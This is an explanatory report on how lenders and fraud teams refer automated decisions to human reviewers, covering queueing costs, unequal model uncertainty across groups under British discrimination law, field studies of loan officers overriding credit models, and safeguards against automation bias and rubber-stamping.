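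Yu and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts when river water is too warm for salmon. They treated missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" then needs review when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a warning needs review only when that chance exceeds 33%. Similarly, wrongly approving a $12,000 loan and wrongly declining it have different costs, so a referral band can extend further on one side of the cut-off than the other.

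The probability that the model's decision is wrong, p, is probably the hardest number to estimate. Yu and colleagues built a separate model to predict errors from six groups of signals, and it ranked risky cases slightly better than the original model's own confidence did. But a simple rule based on that confidence had lower costs, at 0.416 review units a day compared with 0.567. The separate model had to estimate risks close to 1% from limited data, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simple rule. A lender with a well-calibrated score, meaning that predicted default rates match the real ones, can probably start with that score. Selective labels hide the true error rate for declined applicants, so the lender would also need some randomly chosen cases.

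The same figures can also show whether to review before or after the decision takes effect. At p = 0.15 the reviewer changes 13.25% of recommendations, counting both corrections and new mistakes. Reviewing first costs $10 in delay on every case. Reviewing the same cases afterwards avoids that cost, but the bank must undo every decision the reviewer changes. Reviewing first is therefore cheaper if each reversal costs more than about $75 ($10 divided by 0.1325). This assumes that a late correction repairs all the harm. If it doesn't, the case for reviewing first is stronger.

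### Reviewer capacity and queues

When the formula flags more cases worth reviewing than the team can handle, Yu and colleagues show that the firm should review those with the highest expected saving, and that each extra review is then expected to save no more than the one before. If some cases take much longer than others, ranking them by saving per minute makes sense. Fraud teams often have to be very selective. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of online purchases, where analysts might see only the most difficult 5%.

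Suppose a bank has six reviewers who each have seven hours a day for casework, or 42 hours in total. If it refers 12% of its 1,000 daily cases to them and each takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 40 hours. At 9%, they take 30 hours. Referring 12% seems manageable, since it leaves two hours to spare.

But if one reviewer is off sick, the team has only 35 hours, and 15 cases wait until the next day. The full team has two spare hours a day, so it takes two and a half days to clear the backlog. At 9%, the team would have had five spare hours even on the day of the absence.

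Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, make this more precise with a standard result from queueing theory. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 2.5 when the work fills 30 of 42 hours and 20 when it fills 40. The wait also depends on how much the cases vary in length, because one very long file delays everything behind it. If the standard deviation equals the 20-minute average, the average wait is about 8 minutes at 9% and 67 minutes at 12%, so a third more cases makes the wait eight times as long. If every case took exactly 20 minutes, both waits would halve. The formula gives long-run averages for cases that arrive at random, and it treats the six reviewers as one reviewer working six times as fast.

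The quality of the reviews may also fall. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, when the queue is long, each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so a rational reviewer leaves more low-risk and medium-risk cases unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In the loan example, if the chance of catching an error dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, the break-even point would rise from 11.4% to 21.7%, and reviewing the case that was worth $20.50 would lose $20.

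Reviewing the last few cases in a wide band can therefore cost more than it saves. Suppose the 30 extra cases each have a 12% chance of error. By the formula, reviewing them saves $3.40 each, or $102 in total, but it also makes the other 90 customers wait nearly an hour longer. If that wait costs only $2 per customer, the delay costs $180.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule for referring social media posts to human reviewers that accounts for the reviewers' workload. Platforms usually remove the posts that score as most harmful, keep the least harmful and send those between two fixed thresholds to a person. Under the proposed rule, the system refers a post only if the expected benefit of review outweighs the delay it adds for other posts, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The range of scores sent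 for review narrows when reviewers are busy and widens when they have time. They also point out that a borderline score is an imperfect guide to which posts need review, because a post further from the thresholds may belong to an unusually unpredictable type. In lending, the equivalent could be applicants with a severance payment or a temporary drop in income.

In the Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues tested similar ideas on suspicious transfers. When they spread the analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52% of the alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. When they matched the same total hours to when alerts arrived, only 2% expired. A bank can reschedule its analysts this way without hiring anyone or changing its model.

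The researchers then cut the team from six analysts to three. Under a rule with fixed thresholds, 77% of alerts expired, compared with 12% under a rule that sent fewer transfers to review as the queue grew. The second rule also let the bank stop 40% of victims' money before settlement, instead of 24%. With the full team, the fixed rule was better, partly because it blocked the most suspicious transfers without review. It lost 12% of victims' money, compared with 22% for the rule that adjusted to the queue. With half the team, the two rules lost about the same overall. The researchers had to assume how long a review takes and how often analysts are right, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real bank, but the effect of staffing on expired alerts is so large that it probably does.

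### When the software is less certain about some groups

A referral band sends people to review when the model's prediction about them is uncertain, which may happen much more often for some groups than others. People whom lenders have turned away in the past often have short or patchy credit records, which give a model less data. Suppose 800 of the bank's 1,000 daily applicants have long credit histories and 200 have short ones. If the bank refers 8% of the first group and 28% of the second, it reviews 120 cases a day, and nearly half of them are people with short histories, who make up only a fifth of applicants.

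There is some evidence that a model's confidence varies with borrowers' income. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of software that predicts loan defaults, found that filtering out low-confidence cases removed actual defaults at different rates across income tiers. A bank that judged its model only on the remaining cases could misjudge how well it works for some income tiers.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how British discrimination law applies to two ways of handling uncertain predictions. In the first, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In the second, the person always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain.

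Withholding the prediction creates two processes. Applicants from groups the model has less information about end up more often in the slower one, where the result depends more on which loan officer they get. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the firm can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding is difficult to justify when less harmful alternatives exist, such as flagging. Flagging keeps everyone in the same process and retains a prediction that may still be useful.

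Sargeant and colleagues say that flagging is legally preferable but that its effect on decision quality remains unproven. A loan officer may ignore the flag and follow a wrong recommendation. The officer may also treat the flag as a reason to decline someone the model would have approved, which they consider the most troubling result. If that happens more often to members of a protected group, the warning harms the people it should protect.

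Flagging is also only a partial alternative for a high-volume lender, because both designs assume that a person makes every decision. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 cases a day would take 333 hours, and the bank in the example has 42. It still has to decide most cases automatically and refer the rest, and the people it refers still have to wait. As in the second design, it can show the analyst the score and explain why the score is uncertain, but this doesn't reduce the delay.

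Whether the delay harms an applicant depends on what the software would have decided. An applicant it would have approved loses time and risks a worse decision, while one it would have declined gains a chance of getting the loan. A bank worried about unequal treatment could therefore automate more of its uncertain approvals and have its analysts review uncertain declines. It would make some additional bad loans, and the formula can help it estimate whether they would cost more than the reviews.

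The way a lender measures uncertainty also affects which applicants it refers for review. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which is highest when the model puts the chance of default at 50%. Many lenders decline applicants at much lower risk. If the cut-off is a 10% chance of default, a review band based on entropy could miss applicants just above or below the cut-off and include others whom the lender would almost certainly decline. Distance from the cut-off is a better starting point for such a lender.

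Some of the imbalance may come from a fault the bank can fix. A model can be well calibrated across all applicants but badly calibrated for one group, so that its uncertainty about that group is partly an error. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibration or separate thresholds for different groups as possible remedies. Recalibration seems safer to try first, because separate thresholds could mean treating two applicants differently on the basis of a protected characteristic, and British law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination. The bank should also compare waiting times and final decisions between groups, since equal referral rates would not help much if one group's files sat in the queue longer.

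## Whether loan officers' overrides improve on the model

Field studies of lending suggest that loan officers can improve on a model's recommendations when they learn something about the borrower that isn't in the model's data. Researchers call this soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put in a database, such as why a customer's cash flow jumped or whether her family would help with repayments. Models already use hard information, such as income and repayment history. Officers tend to do worse when they second-guess a model on hard information, have ties to the borrower or are behind on a target.

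### A randomised test of extra discretion

Some of the best evidence that discretion can help comes from firms that sell to other firms on credit. A supplier that ships goods before being paid is making a short loan, so it must decide how much each customer may owe. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers in total. The suppliers all used Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time, then turned that prediction into a recommended credit limit.

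At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it to apply their own expertise and private information. Their departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more than the control group's. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total.

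Over the next two months, the slider group had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the control group. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts, perhaps because the model's data already included most of the useful information about them.

Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, payment got worse. But the slider group's sales orders also grew much faster, so some suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A lender that judged such overrides only by late payments would count them as mistakes.

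The experiment compared more discretion with less, and did not test a machine working alone. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation, and their lending differed from it by 62% on average. The platform didn't save the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues had to infer use of the slider from the amounts lent. They also didn't register in advance which customer groups they would compare. One of the researchers sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

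### What officers add and what they lose

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that let AI make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates limited how much it could charge risky borrowers. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and its amount, interest rate and term. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

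The officers often overrode the model. The AI had recommended declining 61% of the loans in the sample, which covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. This figure leaves out applicants whom both the AI and the officer turned down, so it is not the low-side override rate. On average, the officers lent about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2%.

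Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. As a share of the amount lent, the average gain was only 0.2%, with a standard deviation of about 6.2%. Officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans, and their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained.

Even this small gain depends on an assumption about how much customers would have borrowed. In the study's worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%, and the customer borrowed 100,000. The researchers assume that with half the limit she would have borrowed half as much, so they calculate a profit of 3,491 yuan under the AI's terms and 5,933 under the officer's. But the AI's limit would have let her borrow the full 100,000, which would have earned the company about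 6,982 yuan, or about 1,049 more than the officer's terms.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption with evidence that customers borrowed about 0.90 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit limit. When they instead assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it, their results on what makes an override good or bad still held but were much weaker. They also assume that customers would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms.

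The data include only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law doesn't let the company keep rejected applications. The study therefore can't show whether officers were right to decline applicants whom the AI would have approved, although the company says such rejections were rare.

The study is more useful for comparing officers' decisions in different circumstances. The table shows how much better or worse the officers did relative to the AI when each circumstance was present. The effects are in percentage points of the amount lent, so −1.00 means 1,000 yuan less profit on a 100,000-yuan loan. An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

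| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's comments among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26* | +0.48 |
| Comments discuss business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Comments mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
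| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer behind the usual number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
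| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approved in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
| Approved just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

These effects are modest compared with the overall spread. The soft-information effects are between 3.5% and 7.5% of a standard deviation, while the reduction is 16% for a shared home province and 24% for loans from other lenders. Even with all twelve circumstances included, the researchers' model explains only about 3% of the variation, so a bank couldn't use the list to predict which individual overrides will go wrong.

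Some of the labels are also debatable. Algorithm aversion means relying too little on an algorithm even when it would improve the result. Chen and colleagues infer it when officers do worse on borrowers with several lenders, where the AI should have the advantage, or when officers ask for documents the AI has already processed. Asking for documents could equally be ordinary diligence, and the effect of doing so was no longer significant once Chen and colleagues accounted for the other circumstances. But some officers clearly did distrust the model, including one who told them that "we have better judgement than the model."

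The company also pressured officers to approve loans. A large screen in the meeting room showed their progress in real time, and officers who were behind the usual pace made less profitable decisions. Until 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months.

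After the change, soft information about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and the negative effect of a shared home province shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31. But being behind on approvals and working in the busiest hours had larger negative effects than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers worked harder on each decision, relied less on the AI and got more tired. The study had no control group, however, and at about the same time the company separated the loan department from the department that brings in applications, which could explain some of the difference.

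### Disagreeing at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether they saw the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone.

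Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, without making them disagree much more often. It helped them notice when a recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons given, such as a decline accompanied by mostly favourable factors. The main benefit was fewer rejections of good borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as one would expect with an algorithm that was already highly accurate.

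*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both plenty of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. Explanations alone may not be enough, probably because they are of limited use to an officer who has nothing to check them against.

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) claim in *Second Opinions* that people can improve on a model even with the same information. They use data from LendingClub, a US online lender, and treat its income checks as human review of randomly selected borrowers. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those LendingClub checked paid higher interest rates, and the extra interest helped predict who would default.

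LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* casts doubt on this interpretation. Random selection is only one of four reasons for a check, and the others include unusual information and suspected fraud. A borrower whose stated income seems too high for her job could be riskier than another borrower with the same recorded measures. LendingClub has also checked the income or income source on 69.6% of the loans it has issued since 2008, a high share for a random test.

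It's also unclear whether these checks override the price. Some are electronic, and LendingClub says a failed check may lead it to deny the loan or ask for more information, but doesn't mention changing the interest rate. A person who checks payslips also has information that the model lacked. So Woo and colleagues may have found that suspicious applications are riskier, not that people price loans better than the model. A comparison limited to the random checks would be more convincing.

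### When machines do better

The evidence against human judgment is strongest when people and machines work separately. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which randomly assigned about 2 million applications to human underwriters or an automated system, resulting in about 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default, and had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

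The machine was fairly simple. Jansen and colleagues explain in the appendix to the later journal version that it used an equation from a regression, a standard statistical method, while the underwriters used written guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers.

Incentives seem to explain part of the difference. The lender competed in auctions for loans from car dealers, and had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value (for example, more than $25,000 on a $20,000 car). Underwriters who wanted to win the auction could still offer risky borrowers a competitive rate just below that limit. Human-approved loans just below the limit performed particularly badly. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human-approved ones and were 27.9% more profitable.

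*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender that had no algorithm for rating borrowers. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. Liu trained a model on some of the loans, then used the others to estimate how profit would have changed if the lender had given larger loans to the borrowers the model rated most likely to repay. The estimated profit was at least 38% higher. This is a simulation, and borrowers might not repay a larger loan as reliably as a smaller one.

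In Liu's model, 147 variables helped predict repayment, but each officer used only 25 to 56 of them and largely missed how they interact. The officers also overreacted to bad figures that stood out in a borrower's accounts. Yet the part of their decisions that hard information could not explain strongly predicted repayment. The officers were good at finding out what was missing from the file, mainly by phoning the borrower.

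### How both results can be true

A loan officer who forecasts less accurately than a model can still improve its recommendations. Suppose we measure error as average squared error, and errors from different sources are independent, so they add up. The model has an error of 1 from weighing the hard information imperfectly and 3 from lacking soft information, for a total of 4. An officer working alone has an error of 6 on the hard information but only 1 on the soft information, because she learns most of it, for a total of 7. If she starts from the model's forecast and adjusts it only for the soft information she has learned, the total falls to 2, with 1 from the model's use of hard information and 1 from the soft information she missed.

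In practice, her adjustments will also reflect favouritism, fatigue and guesswork. If these add 3 to the error, the total is 5 and the bank would do better with the model alone. But human involvement doesn't always add this much error. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) ran a field experiment on investment advice at a European savings bank and found that giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice did not reduce its quality.

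Whether overrides help also depends on the type of case. In the car loan experiment, the machine's advantage was larger for complex loans, where default was harder to predict. The Chinese officers similarly did worst with borrowers who had several lenders. By contrast, the suppliers with the slider did best with companies about which little was public. This suggests that a bank should send officers the applications that are missing important facts, and be more willing to leave complicated but well-documented applications to the model.

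People may also adapt faster than models when conditions change. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human decisions on US car loans near the credit scores at which lenders began to automate more. Both groups of loans performed about equally before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the automated loans defaulted more often after it began. Underwriters responded to the pandemic by approving smaller, shorter loans, while the models still relied on pre-pandemic data.

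That comparison covers mostly borrowers with fairly high scores. But across lenders, Khoei found a similar decline at fully automated firms compared with those that used both methods, mainly among borrowers with low incomes or credit scores. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, which may explain some of the additional defaults.

### Whether this applies to stronger models

The systems in these studies range from a regression equation introduced in 2013 to the Chinese lender's machine-learning model of 2024. None could interview a customer or read an employer's letter, as a current language model can. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for future AI.

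A better model could reproduce many human adjustments. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined managers who changed the scorecard ratings on commercial loans, and found that fairly simple machine learning could predict their final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Some of their changes made up for the scorecard not distinguishing enough between industries, a flaw the lender could fix in the model. But being able to predict the managers' ratings doesn't show that those ratings were right, and a model trained to copy them would also copy the managers' mistakes.

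Soft information can become hard information once someone records it. To analyse the Chinese officers' comments, the researchers labelled 2,000 of them by hand and trained a language model to classify the rest. A bank could do the same and add the results to its credit model. Someone would still have to ask about the lawsuit, or judge whether a son would pay his father's debts. Language models may also be able to do some of this, but these studies did not test that.

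Newer systems also need tests with real reviewers. *CredWise* (2026) combines a default prediction, explanations and the lender's policies in one output for a person to review. Its data included more than 1.3 million loans, but the test of the combined output checked only whether its parts were present and valid for one applicant, so it can't show whether loan officers would make better overrides with it.

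As models improve, a larger share of overrides will be mistakes unless reviewers improve too. If the model is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, the reviewer in the earlier loan example makes about 9 good overrides and 4 bad ones. If it is wrong in only 3, she makes about 2 good and 5 bad.

Loan officers may also pay less attention as the model improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a better algorithm can lead to worse joint results. The experiment tested this with 181 recruiters reviewing résumés, so it is only indirect evidence about lending. Still, a bank that replaces its model should check its officers' overrides again before giving them the same discretion.

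### How much discretion to grant

None of these experiments compared different limits on discretion, so the evidence for any particular rule is indirect. For loan amounts and interest rates, a bank can apply only part of an officer's adjustment. In the squared-error example, suppose the officer's soft information is worth 2 but her adjustments also add 2 in unrelated error. Applying them in full gives a total error of 4, no better than the model alone. Applying half reduces the total to 3. The best share to apply is:

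share = value of the soft information / (value of the soft information + unrelated error)

If the model recommends $10,000 and the officer recommends $14,000, a bank that applies half of the officer's change would lend $12,000. The bank would have to estimate from past loans what share of the change to apply.

A simple cap, like the limits on the Credit2B slider, mainly prevents very large mistakes. The Chinese lender's worst overrides suggest this could be useful. But officers there also seemed to add more profit the further they raised the loan amount above the AI's recommendation, so a tight cap might cost the bank money. Some of that pattern comes from the assumption about borrowing, so the bank should test a cap before relying on it.

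For approvals and declines, the limit could depend on the type of evidence. A bank might let an analyst make up for a shortfall of up to 20 points with a new fact that she has verified, but only up to 3 points with her own judgment. The woman on parental leave was 6 points short, so the analyst could approve her because of her employer's letter but not because she made a good impression. An applicant who was 30 points short would need a decision from someone more senior.

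Requiring reasons makes this kind of rule enforceable. All the Chinese officers had to give reasons, so the study can't show what difference the requirement made. Longer comments went with better decisions, but a minimum length would probably produce padding. A better form would ask what the new fact is, where it came from and how the officer checked it. It could also show whether the model had already used that fact, which might discourage officers from counting it twice.

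A second signature is easier to justify on larger loans. Suppose 10% of an officer's approvals against the model are bad and lose 30% of the loan amount, while each good one earns 8%. A second reviewer stops 40% of the bad ones but also blocks 5% of the good ones. For a loan of amount A, the expected benefit is:

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30 × A − 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.08 × A = 0.0084A

If the second review costs $35 in labour and delay, it is worthwhile only for loans above about $4,170. The bank would want one for a $12,000 loan but not for a $2,000 loan.

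The second reviewer should not be under the same pressure as the first. If both are behind on their approvals at the end of a long day, the second review may add little. Some problems have simpler solutions than a second review. Only 5% of the Chinese loans involved an officer and borrower from the same province, so the company could give those applications to someone else. It could also take the approval figures off the meeting-room screen.

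A bank may need to allow more discretion in a crisis, which it can only do if it still has experienced officers. Khoei found that lenders that used both human and automated decisions moved more applications to people during the pandemic, but only modestly, because their underwriters had little spare capacity and hiring more was slow and expensive.

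## Giving reviewers the authority, information and time to disagree

A bank can give its analysts wide discretion and still find that they agree with almost every recommendation. The software may be right most of the time. But analysts may also agree because they trust the score more than a letter in the applicant's file, or because disagreeing takes longer and annoys their manager.

Even an analyst who reads the whole file carefully can show automation bias, which means following a wrong recommendation against the evidence. Rubber-stamping, or signing off without a real examination, is often caused by workload or targets.

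In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because they had volume targets to meet, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Training those staff to be more sceptical of the software would probably have achieved little while the targets stayed in place.

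### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination by biased software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the online experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

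The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the lending part, each received a loan of 100 tokens (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 tokens, and chose how much to repay. For the hiring part, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

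Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair version and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade.

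Even so, the professionals followed the generic version as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men with similar characteristics. This bias disappeared with the fair version and became a bias against women with the generic version. The fair version did not remove the bias based on nationality.

However, the professionals often went against the software's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. But the researchers trained the software on the same 528 applicants, so it was probably more accurate than a bank's model would be with new customers.

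The advice changed which gender reviewers favoured even though they rejected this much of it. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that a bank's reviewers are thinking independently or protecting customers from a biased model.

The experiment's results apply less to reviewers who have evidence of their own, because its participants saw only the facts that the software had used and couldn't phone an applicant or read an employer's letter. The lending studies suggest that people do worst when they second-guess a model using only the data it already had.

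The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The group was small and self-selected, but a bank can easily ask its own analysts the same questions.

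### What firms wrongly assume about reviewers

The EDPS lists common assumptions about human oversight that it considers unsafe, including the assumption that reviewers have the authority to decide. Reviewers may hold back because they fear the consequences of an override, particularly if the recommendation later proves right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a complex system.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A bank can check for the same problems by asking its analysts when they last overrode a recommendation and how their manager reacted.

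Another unsafe assumption is that reviewers have a working way to override a decision. The EDPS warns that controls may be slow or unclear, and that some systems give automation priority over manual input. The nightly job that turned an analyst's approval back into a decline would be an example of the latter. A bank can test for this by having an analyst override the decision on a dummy application and checking the next morning that the override is still in place.

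The EDPS's other objections also apply to lending:

| Assumption | The EDPS's objection | Possible example at a lender |
|---|---|---|
| The software will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not detect its own limits, or may have no way to hand over | It confidently declines a man who is living on a severance payment |
| A recommendation doesn't influence the person who decides | It frames the choice, and people defer to apparent expertise | An analyst who has seen "decline" reads the file for reasons to agree |
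| Reviewers know when to step in | Many firms give them no clear procedure | Two analysts disagree about whether confirmed future income counts |
| Reviewers are able to step in | They may be overloaded, or lose attention when errors are rare | An analyst misses one bad recommendation after fifty good ones |
| Reviewers have the right aims | Targets may reward volume or profit | An analyst who is behind for the day confirms the last ten declines |
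| People and software make up for each other's weaknesses | Together they can be slow, biased and inflexible | The applicant waits three days for the same wrong answer |
| Reviewers can compensate for a poor model | They miss subtle errors, and the firm puts off repairs | Analysts correct the same mistake about parental leave every week |

The EDPS illustrates these points mostly with cases from medicine, policing, aviation and welfare. These cases show that each failure can happen, but not how often it happens in banks.

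### The reviewer's screen

In the example of the woman on parental leave, the analyst needs more than a score of 194 and a recommendation to decline. The screen should show the application, the credit bureau's report, the bank statements and the employer's letter, and mark which of them the model used. The analyst also needs a way to phone the applicant or ask for another document without losing her place in the queue.

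The screen should show the model's reasons in a form the reviewer can check. She can compare "Income fell by half in March, minus 25 points" with a letter from the applicant's employer, but "Affordability concerns" is too vague to check. In the microloan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, showing reasons made overrides more selective. But the EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, who chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Such an explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, especially if the reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

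Small design choices may matter too. The EDPS notes that even the colours on a screen can encourage hasty acceptance. A bank that uses a traffic-light system could instead show the analyst the score in plain black text, with neither "approve" nor "decline" preselected.

The bank must also decide whether the analyst judges the case before or after she sees the recommendation. The EDPS suggests asking for her own judgment first when time allows, as some radiology departments do. This makes automation bias easier to detect because the decision record contains both her first view and her final one. Suppose analysts approve 40 of 100 sample files before seeing the recommendations and only 15 afterwards. The recommendations changed at least 25 decisions, and the bank can re-examine those files to see which view was better.

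If judging first adds three minutes to each of 120 cases a day, the bank's six reviewers need six more hours between them, and in the earlier example they had only two to spare. Judging first also requires the analyst to weigh income, debts and payment history unaided, which models generally do better.

A compromise is to have the reviewer list the facts that seem important, and say whether each helps or hurts the applicant, before she sees the recommendation and makes the decision. This records her reading of the employer's letter before the score can influence it, and she can still use the model's assessment of everything else. None of these studies tested this arrangement, so a bank should try it on a sample before adopting it.

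Agreeing and disagreeing should take about the same effort. If an analyst can confirm a decline with one click but needs 15 minutes to write a memo overriding it, five overrides take her 75 minutes, enough time to review nearly four cases at 20 minutes each. The simplest remedy is to ask for a short reason either way. This slows down confirmations, but it also produces evidence of real examination, which European and Colorado law may require.

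Requiring a second signature on large overrides can be worthwhile, but it upsets this balance. The bank can limit this effect by routing the file to the second reviewer automatically, so the first analyst has no further work, and by giving the first analyst full credit for the case. It can also send the second reviewer some of the declines that the first analyst confirmed.

The form should record the reason as a code plus free text. Codes let the bank count how often analysts rely on new income evidence or policy exceptions. The text records the specific fact, such as "Employer's letter confirms return at full pay on 1 July; checked by phoning the company's main number." Confirmations need their own codes, such as "new evidence, but too weak to change the result". One code should instead send cases with wrong data for correction. If "other" is the first item on the menu, analysts will probably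 choose it most often.

### Time and protection from blame

The EDPS says reviewers need enough time but gives no figure, because a simple classification takes less time to check than a judgment does. A bank can find its own figure by timing several analysts as they review a mix of files without a target to meet. If a careful review takes 20 minutes on average, an analyst with seven hours for casework could finish 21 cases, but only if she never had to wait for anyone to call back. A daily target of 21 would give her a reason to avoid phoning applicants, even though loan officers often get information the model doesn't have from those calls.

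Time stamps can reveal some rubber-stamping. If an analyst confirms a decline after 40 seconds without opening the employer's letter, she can't have considered the letter. A long review proves much less, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.

Analysts also face lopsided blame. If an analyst overrides the model to approve an applicant who then defaults, the loss appears in the accounts beside her name, but if she wrongly confirms a decline, nobody finds out. Agreeing with every recommended decline is therefore the safest course for her career.

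Suppose a reviewer overrides the model to approve ten loans of $12,000. Nine earn 8%, or $960 each, and one loses 30%, or $3,600. The bank has made $5,040 overall, but a manager who looks only at defaults will see one bad override. It would be fairer to judge her overrides as a group, and to judge each decision by what she knew at the time. For example, she did nothing wrong if she checked a letter from the borrower's employer and the employer went bankrupt a month later.

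The June 2026 consultation draft on AI from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, similarly recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The FSB says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Protecting reviewers shouldn't extend to favouritism or careless work, so the bank still has to check overrides for personal ties and missing evidence.

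### Test cases with known errors

Reviewers tend to become less alert when errors are rare. Airports deal with this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable times, then telling the screener at once whether she caught them. The EDPS presents this as a model for other kinds of oversight. It also cites research in which exposure to system failures during training reduced automation bias.

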